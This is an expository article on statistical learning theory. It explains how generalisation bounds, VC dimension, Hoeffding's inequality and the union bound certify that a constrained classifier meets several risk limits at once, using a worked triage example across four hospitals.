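# How generalisation bounds and the union bound certify that a trained model meets several constraints at once

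## What it means for a trained model to meet several constraints

Constrained learning is the part of machine learning theory that covers models that must meet explicit requirements as well as do a task well. A bank may want a credit model that predicts defaults accurately and also approves men and women at similar rates. A hospital may want a diagnostic model that raises few false alarms and also misses few sick patients. Each requirement applies to a whole population, including future applicants or patients, but the developer has only a finite sample of records.

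A generalisation bound is an inequality that, with high probability, limits how far a model's average performance on a sample can be from its average performance on the population the sample was drawn from. Each requirement needs its own bound, and all the bounds must hold at the same time. The standard way to show that they do, with high probability, is the union bound, an elementary inequality about probabilities.

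### The constrained learning problem

Training picks one model h from a hypothesis class H, the set of all models under consideration. A loss function ℓ_i assigns a number to each prediction that h makes, given the input x and the correct answer y. The risk R_i(h) is the expected loss of h on a population D_i:

R_i(h) = E[ℓ_i(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D_i.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, state the problem in a general form. With expected-value requirements only, it reads:

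minimise R_0(h) over h in H, subject to R_i(h) ≤ c_i for i = 1, …, m.

R_0 is the objective, and R_1 to R_m are the constraint risks. The constraint level c_i is the largest value of R_i(h) that the developer or a regulator will accept. Each risk has its own loss and its own population, so one constraint can concern a subgroup of patients while another concerns inputs that an attacker has altered.

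Nobody can solve this problem as written, because the D_i are unknown. The developer has N_i independent samples from each D_i and can compute only the empirical constraint risk R̂_i(h), the average loss over those samples. A training algorithm therefore cannot evaluate R_i(h) for even a single model. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, contrast this with a constraint on the parameters, such as a cap on the size of the weights, which the algorithm can enforce exactly.

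Developers often add a penalty for each violation to the training objective instead of imposing constraints. Chamon and Ribeiro point out that the classical theory then guarantees only that the total generalises. The total can be low even when the model seriously violates one requirement, if it does well enough on everything else. With a constraint, good performance elsewhere cannot offset a violation.

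### What an average covers and what it hides

Constraints on expected values cover most of the rates that people write into specifications. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate. The same loss gives the missed-case rate when the population is restricted to sick patients, and the false-alarm rate when it is restricted to healthy patients. Restricting the population further, for example to women over sixty, gives the rate for that group. The loss can take more than two values. For example, if reviewers score a system's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 10, the average score over a population of requests is also an R_i(h).

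Less obvious requirements can also be written as constraints. Chamon and Ribeiro express fairness as invariance, with a loss that measures how much the model's output changes when only the applicant's gender changes. For robustness, they keep the ordinary loss but change the population D_i to adversarially perturbed inputs. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) adds calibration and recall (the share of true cases that the model catches).

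However, a constraint on an average does not control how errors are distributed across cases. A missed-case rate of 10% could mean that every sick patient has a 10% chance of being missed, or that the model always catches 90% of sick patients and always misses the rest, perhaps those with unusual symptoms. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) criticise expected-value constraints in general because they limit neither how often individual cases violate the requirement nor how badly. When there are several constraints, different regions of the input space can also violate different requirements, so all the constraints may hold on average even though no single region satisfies all of them.

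The stricter alternative is a pointwise constraint, which requires ℓ_j(h(x), y) ≤ c_j for almost every case, meaning all cases outside a set of probability zero. In the fairness example, this limits the effect of changing an applicant's gender for almost every applicant, rather than just the average effect. If a loss takes only the values 0 and 1, it is at most 0.10 only when it is 0, so a pointwise limit of 0.10 on missed cases amounts to a ban on them.

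A chance constraint is less strict because it allows the loss to exceed c_j in a small share α of cases. The share of violations is the expected value of a loss that equals 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, so a chance constraint is also an expected-value constraint, while a pointwise constraint is not. For pointwise constraints, Boero and colleagues give an example in which the measured averages are close to the true ones for every model in the class at once, yet no sample size is large enough for every distribution. What follows concerns expected values.

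### A triage classifier for four hospitals

Suppose a group of four hospitals wants a classifier to decide which arriving patients need urgent examination. The classifier computes a weighted sum of 20 measurements from each patient, adds an offset, and flags the patient if the result is zero or more. H contains every such rule, one for each choice of weights and offset.

The VC dimension d is a standard measure of how flexible such a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, proves that d for linear classifiers with an offset is the number of features plus one, so d = 21 here.

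The hospitals want few false alarms, subject to a missed-case rate of at most 10% among the sick patients at each site.

| Symbol | Meaning in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | linear classifiers on 20 features, with an offset | d = 21 |
| R_0(h) | false-alarm rate among healthy patients (D_0) | to be minimised |
| R_i(h) | missed-case rate among sick patients at hospital i (D_i) | i = 1, …, 4 |
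| c_i | constraint level | 0.10 at every hospital |
| N_i | number of sick patients in the data from hospital i | varies |
| ε | tolerance | 0.05 |
| δ | failure probability | 0.05 |

N_i counts sick patients only. A healthy patient's record carries no information about how often the classifier misses the sick.

H contains two useless classifiers, one that flags everybody (zero weights and a positive offset) and one that flags nobody (zero weights and a negative offset). The first has R_i(h) = 0 at all four hospitals and R_0(h) = 1, so some model in H always meets the constraints, whatever the patients are like. The second has R_0(h) = 0 but misses every sick patient, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a model meets the constraints.

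### What the guarantee means

The hospitals would like to be able to assert the following about the classifier h that comes out of training:

With probability at least 1 − δ, R_i(h) ≤ c_i + ε for all i = 1, …, m.

In numbers: with probability at least 95%, the classifier misses no more than 15% of sick patients at every one of the four hospitals.

The statement includes the tolerance ε because a finite sample measures a rate only approximately. Reliably separating a true rate of 10% from one of 10.01% would take many millions of patients. The statement includes the failure probability δ because the sample may be very unrepresentative. Hospital 1, for example, might by chance contribute only easy cases. Scott and Nowak (2005) observe in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* that an unfavourable training sample, however unlikely, can lead to arbitrarily poor performance, so no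 absolute limit on a learned classifier's error rates can be guaranteed.

It is easy to misread the 95%. The probability is over the draw of the data. Imagine a thousand hospital groups with identical patient populations, each of which collects its own records and trains its own classifier by the same method. On average, at most fifty of them end up with a classifier that misses more than 15% of the sick somewhere. Any one group has a single classifier with four fixed, unknown missed-case rates, and for that classifier the inequalities are simply true or false. (If the training method itself uses random numbers, for instance to choose its starting point, the probability covers those as well.)

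The 95% is not the chance that the next patient gets the right decision. For a sick patient at hospital 2, that chance is 1 − R_2(h), which can be as low as 85% even when the guarantee is true. The 95% is also not the share of weeks in which the observed missed-case rate stays under 15%. A hospital that has a true rate of exactly 10% and sees ten sick patients a week will miss two or more of them in about a quarter of weeks, even though its true rate is within the limit.

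The words "for all i" stand inside the probability, so the 95% applies to all four hospitals together. A weaker claim is that, for each hospital taken separately, R_i(h) ≤ 0.15 with probability at least 95%. Suppose that each of these four statements fails with probability exactly 5%. The probability that all four are true then depends on how the failures overlap. If the same draws of data spoil all four, it is still 95%. If the failures are independent, it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If no two failures ever coincide, it is 80%. The four statements concern the same classifier, trained on the same pool of records, and nobody knows how their failures overlap, so a director who holds four separate 95% certificates can claim only 80% for the group.

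### PAC learning and its constrained version

The standard definition of successful learning from samples, without constraints, goes back to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984 and goes by the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class H is PAC learnable if there is a learning algorithm and a sample size N_H(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution D_0, the algorithm needs only N_H(ε, δ) samples to return a model h with

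R_0(h) ≤ (smallest R_0 in H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

"Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Valiant's original version assumed that some model in the class makes no errors. The version above, called agnostic, drops that assumption. The sample size may depend on H, ε and δ but not on the distribution, so it must suffice for every distribution. Sutherland's *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for binary classifiers and the error rate, such a sample size exists exactly when the VC dimension of H is finite.

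A PAC guarantee for the triage problem would be worthless on its own. Flagging nobody gives the lowest possible false-alarm rate, so an algorithm that always returned that rule would be a perfect PAC learner for R_0. Chamon and Ribeiro make the same point about fairness: a classifier that fails the fairness requirement serves no fair purpose, however accurate it is. Their definition of probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learning adds the missing half. Let P* be the smallest value of R_0 among the models in H that truly meet the constraints. H is PACC learnable if, for every ε, every δ and every choice of D_0, …, D_m, some number N_H(ε, δ) of samples from each distribution is enough to obtain an h that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies both

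R_0(h) ≤ P* + ε (near-optimal), and

R_i(h) ≤ c_i + ε for i = 1, …, m (near-feasible).

For a pointwise constraint they ask instead that it hold on a set of cases with probability at least 1 − ε.

The near-feasibility condition is exactly the hospitals' target statement. On its own, it is easy to satisfy by flagging everyone, but the near-optimality condition rules that out. A single δ covers both conditions, so in the triage example five inequalities must hold at once.

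The learned classifier may miss up to 15% of the sick, while P* is the best false-alarm rate among classifiers that miss at most 10%. The learned classifier can therefore achieve a false-alarm rate below P* by missing more than 10% of the sick. Later definitions by Chamon and colleagues and by Boero and colleagues limit how far below P* it can go, because they require R_0(h) to lie within a set distance of P* on either side.

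For bounded losses, Chamon and Ribeiro state a theorem that PACC learning is no harder than PAC learning, in that the same classes are learnable and a sample size proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² suffices in both settings. Their learner is constrained empirical risk minimisation, which picks the model with the lowest training loss among those that meet the constraints on the sample. The result needs some care, because Chamon and colleagues later found a PAC learnable class on which this procedure can fail. Rahimi and colleagues also question the requirement that one sample size work for every distribution. They argue that for methods that attach weights to the constraints, the necessary sample size depends on the populations, in particular on how much room they leave for satisfying the constraints.

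The idea of optimising one error rate while capping another comes from Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. In the classical theory, the statistician fixes a limit on the false-alarm probability and looks for the test with the fewest misses. When both distributions are known, the best test compares their likelihood ratio with a threshold. Scott and Nowak study the same problem when the distributions are unknown and a classifier has to be learned from examples. They credit Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel with the first theoretical treatment, and derive PAC-style bounds on both error rates at once. Their motivating case is tumour diagnosis, with a cap on the share of healthy patients sent for needless treatment. They note that the two classes can be swapped, which gives the triage problem with a single hospital. They also explain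 that one might prefer a cap to the usual alternative of assigning a penalty to each kind of error, because it is hard to say objectively how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed cancer, and it may be easier to say what rate is tolerable.

### The union bound and Hoeffding's inequality

Two inequalities do most of the work in proving statements like the hospitals' target. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, concerns any events A_1, …, A_m:

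Pr(at least one A_i happens) ≤ Pr(A_1) + … + Pr(A_m).

The union bound follows from counting how many of the events happen. This count is at least 1 whenever any of them happens, so the probability that at least one happens is at most the expected count, which is the sum of their probabilities.

If the guarantee at each of the four hospitals has a 5% chance of failing, the probability that at least one fails is at most 20%. All four therefore hold with probability at least 80%, which is the director's figure. The union bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, which matters here because the four guarantees share a classifier.

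Hoeffding's inequality supplies the individual probabilities. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, it limits the chance that a sum of independent, bounded random variables strays far from its expected value. For the average of N losses between 0 and 1, it becomes

Pr(R_i(h) − R̂_i(h) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²).

This is the direction that matters for safety, where the true risk is worse than the measured one. To push the right-hand side down to δ, solve exp(−2Nε²) ≤ δ for N:

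N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.05, ln(20) is about 3.00 and 2ε² is 0.005, so N has to be at least 600.

Hospital 1 could use that number to certify a triage rule that its doctors wrote down before anyone looked at the data. They would take the records of 600 sick patients, drawn independently from D_1, and certify the rule only if it missed 60 cases or fewer. If the rule's true missed-case rate were 15% or more, the chance that they would certify it would be at most 5%.

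The law of large numbers would not have been enough for this, because it implies only that the measured rate of a fixed rule eventually settles on the true rate. As Sutherland (2025) stresses in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, that gives no information about a sample of any particular size. Hoeffding's inequality holds at every N and for any population, provided that the samples are independent and the losses bounded. Because it is so general, its bound is somewhat loose. In the example just given, the exact probability of 60 or fewer misses at a true rate of 15% is below one in a thousand, well under the 5% that the inequality allows.

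The required sample size is more sensitive to precision than to confidence. Halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the requirement, to about 2,400 patients, while cutting δ tenfold, to 0.005, raises it only from 600 to 1,060. If the losses range from 0 to B instead of from 0 to 1, the requirement grows by a factor of B² for the same tolerance. But a harm score from 0 to 10 with a tolerance of half a point needs the same 600 samples as a missed-case rate with a tolerance of 0.05, because both tolerances are 5% of the range. Limiting errors in both directions, so that the measured rate is neither too low nor too high, requires replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which raises the original figure of 600 to 738.

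These numbers are for one hospital and one rule fixed before drawing the data. With four hospitals, each needs somewhat more data to keep the joint failure probability at 5%. The trained classifier is a bigger difficulty. Training selects it because it does well on these records, so its losses on them are no longer independent, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

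## Bounding the error on one constraint for every model in the class

The usual way to certify a trained classifier is to prove that measured and true risks are within ε of each other for every model in H at once. This property is called uniform convergence. The trained classifier belongs to H, so the guarantee applies to it. We consider only one constraint here, so we write N for N_i.

### How selection spoils a bound for one model

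Suppose hospital 1 has records of only 20 sick patients and a pool of 10,000 triage rules. Each rule scrambles the patient's record number in its own way and flags the patient if the result is even. This amounts to tossing a coin, so every rule has a true missed-case rate of 50%.

A rule looks feasible if it misses at most 2 of the 20 patients. A rule that misses half of all sick patients has a 211/2²⁰ chance of this, or about 1 in 5,000, so a hospital that picked one such rule in advance and tested it would rarely be misled. But in a pool of 10,000 such rules, two look feasible on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If any does, an algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest misses will choose one, and the hospital will record a missed-case rate of 10% or less for a rule that misses half of sick patients.

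More records reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 600 records, coin-tossing rules practically never pass. But a rule with a true miss rate of 15% has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of missing 60 patients or fewer, so a pool of 10,000 such rules would again contain two, on average, that look feasible.

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. The more poor archers take part, the more likely it is that one of them hits the bullseye by luck and is chosen. Hoeffding's inequality relies on sampled and future patients being interchangeable, and selection destroys this property. If the rule is fixed in advance, the property holds, and the average loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the risk. If training chose the rule, swapping a sampled patient for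 a future one might have led to a different rule.

Seldin also gives an extreme case, in which a model has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even date. There are 2n students, the sample contains n of them, and the class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the IDs. Some model in the class therefore fits the sample perfectly, but its predictions are no better than chance for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total. Its measured error is 0 and its expected true error is at least 25%.

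Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each rule in these examples. It bounds the probability of drawing a sample that is misleading about a given h. But different rules have different misleading samples, and for training we need to bound the probability of drawing a sample that is misleading about any of them.

### A finite class of models

If H is finite, the union bound supplies that limit directly. For each model, let the bad event be that its true risk exceeds its measured risk by ε or more. Hoeffding's inequality gives each bad event a probability of at most exp(−2Nε²), and there are |H| of them, so

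Pr(R_i(h) − R̂_i(h) ≥ ε for some h in H) ≤ |H| exp(−2Nε²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ [ln|H| + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²).

The only change from the single-model formula is the term ln|H|. For the pool of 10,000 rules, with ε = δ = 0.05, the requirement rises from 600 patients to 2,442. Each tenfold increase in the size of the pool adds only about 460 patients, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

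The union bound can allow a different failure probability for each model. A developer gives each model h a weight π(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and allows its bad event a probability of π(h)δ. The tolerance for h is then √{ln(1/(π(h)δ))/(2N)}, which is smaller for models with larger weights. Seldin calls the result the Occam's razor bound, and it also applies to infinite classes whose members can be listed one by one. The developer has to fix the weights before seeing the data.

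There are uncountably many linear classifiers in the triage example, since their weights can be any real numbers. On a computer, though, the 20 weights and the offset are stored in a limited number of bits. With 32 bits each, there are at most 2⁶⁷² classifiers, ln|H| is about 466, and the formula requires about 94,000 sick patients. With 16 bits each, it requires about 47,000. The storage format has this large effect on the requirement, even though it hardly affects how the classifier treats patients, because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of enormous numbers of classifiers that differ only in the last decimal place of one weight and fail on the same samples. Seldin makes the general point that the richness of the class matters, rather than the number of models in it.

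### From infinitely many models to finitely many labellings

One way to measure the richness of a class is to count the different labellings its models can produce on a finite set of points. For example, one class contains every rule that flags a patient when a single measurement is below some cut-off. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but on N patients with different measurements the rules can produce only N + 1 different sets of flags: nobody, the patient with the lowest value, the two lowest, and so on. The growth function Π_H(N) is the largest number of different labellings that the models in H can produce on any N points. It is N + 1 for the cut-off rules and 2^N for a class that can label every set of points in every way.

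The union bound can't be applied directly to these labellings instead of the models, because two classifiers that produce the same labelling can have different true risks. They flag the same patients in the sample, so their measured risks are equal, but they may treat future patients differently. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary sample instead of with the population.

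The second sample consists of N more independent records from D_i, and its usual name is the ghost sample. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, nobody needs to collect it. Write R̂′_i(h) for the average loss of h on it. Suppose that on the real sample some model h has a measured risk more than ε away from its true risk. The ghost sample had no influence on which model this is, so R̂′_i(h) is an ordinary average of N independent losses. By Chebyshev's inequality, it lies within ε/2 of the true risk with probability at least 1/2, as long as Nε² ≥ 2 (at ε = 0.05, this means 800 records). Whenever it does, the two averages differ by more than ε/2. It follows that

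Pr(|R_i(h) − R̂_i(h)| > ε for some h) ≤ 2 Pr(|R̂′_i(h) − R̂_i(h)| > ε/2 for some h).

The right-hand side no longer involves the population, only the losses on 2N records, so models that label those records identically count as one.

The next step shows that one labelling is unlikely to produce a large difference. Arrange the records in N pairs, each with one real and one ghost record. Since all the records are independent draws from the same distribution, tossing a coin for each pair to decide which record counts as the real one changes no probabilities. Now hold the 2N records and one labelling of them fixed, so that the coins are the only source of chance. The difference between the two averages is then an average of N independent terms between −1 and 1, each with mean zero. Hoeffding's inequality gives it a probability of at most 2 exp(−Nε²/8) of exceeding ε/2 in size. As *From Approximation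 to Emergence* (2026) notes, the union bound then has to cover only the patterns on the combined sample, of which there are at most Π_H(2N). Altogether,

Pr(|R_i(h) − R̂_i(h)| > ε for some h) ≤ 4 Π_H(2N) exp(−Nε²/8).

This bound is useful only if the growth function grows more slowly than the exponential shrinks. If Π_H(2N) were 2^(2N), the right-hand side would increase with the sample size.

### The Sauer-Shelah lemma

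In terms of the growth function, the VC dimension d is the largest N for which Π_H(N) = 2^N. Beyond d points the class must lose at least one labelling, and the Sauer-Shelah lemma shows that it then loses nearly all of them:

Π_H(N) ≤ C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d) ≤ (eN/d)^d for N ≥ d,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j points out of N. The growth function therefore changes from exponential to polynomial growth at d, with no intermediate cases. For the cut-off rules d is 1, and the first bound gives exactly N + 1.

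A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and the empty set counts as shattered. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves the lemma by showing something slightly stronger, that the number of ways the class can label any N points is at most the number of subsets of those points that it shatters. The class shatters no subset with more than d points, so counting the subsets of size d or less gives the lemma's bound.

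The claim follows by induction on the number of points. If we remove one point, p, each labelling of the remaining points extends to p in either one way or both ways. The total number of labellings is therefore the number of labellings of the remaining points plus the number of those that extend in both ways. By the induction hypothesis, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets without p. The second is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain p, because if the labellings that extend in both ways shatter a set, the class also shatters that set with p added.

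Several people, including Micha Perles, found the lemma independently. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David repeat a story from Gil Kalai that Perles forgot he had proved it and later proved it again.

For the triage classifiers, d = 21. There are about 10^51,777 possible sets of flags for 172,000 patients, but by the lemma the linear classifiers can produce at most about 10^91 of them. The infinite class can therefore be treated as a finite one whose size has a natural logarithm of only about 210.

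Here d equals the number of adjustable weights, counting the offset, which is common but not true of every class. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, describes a class with one parameter and infinite VC dimension, which labels a number x by the sign of sin(αx). For any list of labels, some α produces exactly those labels at the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. When d is infinite, no sample size guarantees uniform convergence for every population.

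### The number of patients for one constraint

More careful versions of the ghost-sample argument improve the exponent. The one that Vapnik (1999) states in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* has exp(−Nε²) in place of exp(−Nε²/8). Inserting the Sauer-Shelah bound for 2N points, setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the standard VC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

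|R_i(h) − R̂_i(h)| ≤ ε(N, δ) = √{[d(ln(2N/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / N}.

Burges writes out the same expression, for the direction in which the true risk is the larger.

In the triage example, the loss is 1 when the classifier fails to flag a sick patient. Among sick patients, the pattern of losses is the pattern of flags with 0 and 1 exchanged, so there are as many loss patterns as labellings, and d = 21 applies. We solve ε(N, 0.05) = 0.05 for N numerically, because N also appears inside the logarithm, and get about 85,800 sick patients from one hospital. A rule fixed in advance needed 738 patients for the same two-sided guarantee.

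The guarantee weakens quickly with fewer records. The tolerance is 13 percentage points with 10,000 sick patients. With 600 it is 43 points, so a classifier with a measured missed-case rate of 10% might have a true rate as high as 53%. The hospital would need records from about 395,000 sick patients to reach a tolerance of 2.5 points.

These figures depend heavily on the version of the theorem. The table compares five versions for one constraint with d = 21 and ε = δ = 0.05.

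| Version | Distinguishing feature | Sick patients required |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost-sample proof as set out above | exponent Nε²/8 | 840,000 |
| Vapnik; Burges | exponent Nε² | 85,800 |
| Chamon and colleagues | simpler bound on the growth function | 105,000 |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | δ in the denominator | 40 million |
| Vapnik, relative version | for a measured rate of 10% | 48,600 |

Chamon and colleagues start from Vapnik's inequality but simplify it, so that the growth function enters as roughly (2N)^d instead of (2eN/d)^d.

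The 40 million figure comes from a textbook proof designed for teaching. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David bound the average size of the largest gap and then apply Markov's inequality, which makes the tolerance proportional to 1/δ, where the other versions have a logarithm. They say the result isn't the tightest possible. Their printed proof also mistakenly applies Hoeffding's inequality for variables with a range of 1 to terms that run from −1 to 1, and correcting this would raise the requirement further.

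The last row shows a real improvement, and it suits constraints well. Vapnik points out that the plain bound has to allow for the models with the largest random fluctuations, which are those with true risks near 1/2. A classifier that misses half of the sick is of no interest to the hospitals. The relative version scales the tolerance with the risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

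R_i(h) − R̂_i(h) ≤ 2 ε(N, δ) √R_i(h).

This bound is tighter than the plain one whenever the true risk is below 1/4. If a classifier's measured miss rate is 10%, a sample of about 48,600 patients is enough to guarantee a true miss rate of at most 15%. If the classifier misses nobody in the sample, about 14,100 patients are enough to guarantee a true miss rate of at most 5%.

### The sharper order and its constants

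All these versions retain a logarithm of N multiplied by d. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, recount how later work removed it. The technique, known as chaining, approximates each model by a sequence of closer and closer representatives and applies the union bound to the small differences between successive ones. Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand supplied the main ingredients. The resulting sample size is of order

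(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

and no better order is possible if the guarantee has to hold for every population.

The theorem gives the sample size only up to a constant factor, so although this expression equals about 9,600 for the triage problem, the apparent ninefold saving is not guaranteed. The known constants can be very large. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) proves an explicit version for a related task, in which the model with the lowest measured risk must have a true risk within ε of the best in the class. A sample of 2¹⁶(d + ln(2/δ))/ε² is enough, or about 647 million patients. The older VC bound needs 395,000 for the same task. It is applied with a tolerance of ε/2 because the measured risk can be ε/2 too low for the chosen model and ε/2 too high for the best one. Chaining eliminates a logarithm that is about 10 in this example, but with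 the constant 2¹⁶, that logarithm would have to be around 19,000 before the sharper bound required fewer patients.

The lower bounds also have loose constants. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016) reports that one textbook calculated a constant as 1/8 when its proof yields 512, which is about 4,000 times larger. The sharper order is therefore the right guide to how data requirements scale. Doubling d roughly doubles the data needed, and halving ε quadruples it. The older formula is better for calculating an actual number of patients.

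### Losses that take more than two values

Counting labellings makes sense only for losses of 0 and 1. A harm score from 0 to 10, or any other loss between 0 and B, first has to be cut into yes-or-no questions. For each level b, ask whether the loss exceeds b. The expected loss is the integral of the answers' probabilities:

R_i(h) = ∫₀ᴮ Pr(ℓ_i(h(x), y) > b) db.

The measured risk is the same integral, with shares of the sample in place of probabilities. If every share is within ε of its probability for all models and all levels b at once, the measured and true risks differ by at most Bε.

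Chamon and colleagues define the VC dimension of H with respect to a loss as the VC dimension of these thresholded losses. It is the largest number of cases for which the yes-or-no answers can form every possible pattern as h varies over H and b varies between 0 and B. Thresholding doesn't change a 0/1 loss, so the definition reduces to the ordinary one in that case. With this definition, the bound has the same form as before, multiplied by B.

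Complexity is defined for a model class and a loss together, so two constraints on the same classifier can have different complexities. Suppose the hospitals add a fairness constraint that changing a patient's recorded sex should alter the triage decision in at most 10% of cases. The loss is 1 when the decisions for the original record and the altered copy differ. Computing this loss for 2N patients requires the classifier's decisions on 4N records, so the number of loss patterns is at most Π_H(4N), compared with at most Π_H(2N) for the missed-case loss. The number of patients required rises from about 85,800 to about 92,300. Chamon and colleagues also assume in their theorem that uniform convergence holds for each loss separately, with its own error term.

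Rademacher complexity is an alternative measure that works for real-valued losses without thresholds. Attach a random sign σ_n, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each record in the sample, and find the model whose losses agree best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average level of agreement:

R_N = E[ max over h in H of (1/N) Σ σ_n ℓ_i(h(x_n), y_n) ],

where the expectation covers both the signs and the sample. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

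R_i(h) ≤ R̂_i(h) + 2R_N + √{ln(1/δ)/(2N)}.

If H contains a single model, its losses can't depend on the signs, so R_N is 0 and the inequality is exactly Hoeffding's bound for a fixed model. At the other extreme, if H can produce every pattern of 0/1 losses, some model has a loss of 1 wherever the sign is positive and 0 elsewhere. R_N is then 1/2, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

Unlike the VC dimension, R_N depends on the population. Suppose all 20 measurements at hospital 3 are linear combinations of the same three underlying quantities. On that hospital's patients, the linear classifiers can produce only as many labellings as a class with d = 4, and R_N is correspondingly small. The VC dimension of H is still 21, because it also covers populations in which the measurements vary freely. R_N gives a better bound, but like the risk itself, it involves an unknown distribution,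 so the developer has to estimate R_N from the sample or find an upper limit for it.

Some real-valued classes have an infinite VC dimension only because their functions can vary by tiny amounts. The fat-shattering dimension does not count variations smaller than a chosen scale γ. It is the largest number of points, each with its own reference value, at which the functions can realise every pattern of being at least γ/2 above or at least γ/2 below those values. Alon and colleagues proved in October 2026 that if this dimension is a finite number d, a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough to bring every function's sample average within γ + ε of its expected value. Earlier results either needed extra logarithmic factors or left an error of several times γ. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the sample size, so it can't be used to calculate how many patients are needed for a constraint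 on harm scores.

### Why the optimiser doesn't matter

Whether all measured risks are within ε of the true ones depends only on the sample and the class, not on the training algorithm. If they are, the bound holds for whichever model in H the developer ends up with, even if the optimiser stopped halfway or got stuck at a poor solution, or a doctor adjusted the weights by hand. Even someone who read all the records and picked a classifier from H to make the certificate false would fail in at least 95% of draws.

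The search for a good classifier under constraints is often computationally hard, and there may be no way to tell whether the optimiser has succeeded. Because the bound holds for every classifier in the class, the developer can still limit the final classifier's true miss rate by counting its misses on the training records. With 86,000 sick patients from hospital 1, a classifier that misses 10% of them has a true miss rate of at most 15%. If the optimiser failed to meet the constraint and the classifier misses 13%, the upper limit is 18%. However, a guarantee that the false-alarm rate is close to the best achievable requires the optimiser to have come close to the minimum.

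The certificate requires that the final model belong to H and that the developer fixed H without looking at the data. A majority vote of three linear classifiers is not a linear classifier, so a bound with d = 21 doesn't cover it. If the hospitals record 100 measurements and the developer picks the 20 most promising after examining the same patients, the class must include every linear classifier on any 20 of the 100. Another union bound over the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose the measurements adds the logarithm of that number, about 48, to the numerator of the VC bound. This raises the requirement for one constraint from 86,000 sick patients to about 107,000. Allowing classifiers that use all 100 measurements would raise d to 101 and the requirement to about 405,000.

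## Combining the constraints and dividing the failure probability

The VC bound so far covers one hospital. To make a single statement about all four, the hospitals apply it at each site with a smaller failure probability, then use the union bound to add up these probabilities.

### The simultaneous guarantee

Let δ_i be the failure probability for constraint i, and let ε_i be the tolerance that uniform convergence gives for N_i samples at that failure probability. With the VC bound, ε_i = ε(N_i, δ_i). The guarantee for constraint i fails if the sample from D_i is misleading about at least one model:

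E_i: |R_i(h) − R̂_i(h)| > ε_i for some h in H.

Uniform convergence means that Pr(E_i) ≤ δ_i. By the union bound,

Pr(at least one of E_1, …, E_m happens) ≤ δ_1 + … + δ_m.

If none of these events happens, every measured risk is within its tolerance of the true risk, for every model and every constraint. This includes ĥ, the model that training returns. If ĥ meets the constraints on the sample, so that R̂_i(ĥ) ≤ c_i for every i, then

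R_i(ĥ) ≤ R̂_i(ĥ) + ε_i ≤ c_i + ε_i for i = 1, …, m,

with probability at least 1 − (δ_1 + … + δ_m).

In the triage example, the hospitals can split δ = 0.05 into four shares of 0.0125. The VC bound then requires about 86,400 sick patients from each hospital, instead of 85,800. If the trained classifier misses at most 10% of these patients at every site, the hospitals can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 15% of all sick patients at every site.

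Training uses the records from all four hospitals, so ĥ depends on all of them. This does not affect the probability of E_i, because E_i is defined over every model in H and therefore depends only on the records from hospital i.

Different constraints can use different kinds of bound. For example, one hospital might use a bound based on Rademacher complexity while the others use the VC bound. If all four hospitals use Vapnik's relative version, the number of patients each hospital needs rises from 48,600 for one constraint to about 49,000 for four.

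The individual bounds don't have to hold for every model in the class, as long as they hold for the trained one. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) compares a learned policy with the demonstrator it imitates, under every reward function in a finite set R. The proof applies a theorem about one reward function to each function in R with failure probability δ/|R|, then adds these probabilities to get δ. This works because the learning rule uses neither the reward function nor the confidence level. If it used either, the |R| bounds could be about different policies, and adding their failure probabilities would not show that any single policy satisfies all the bounds.

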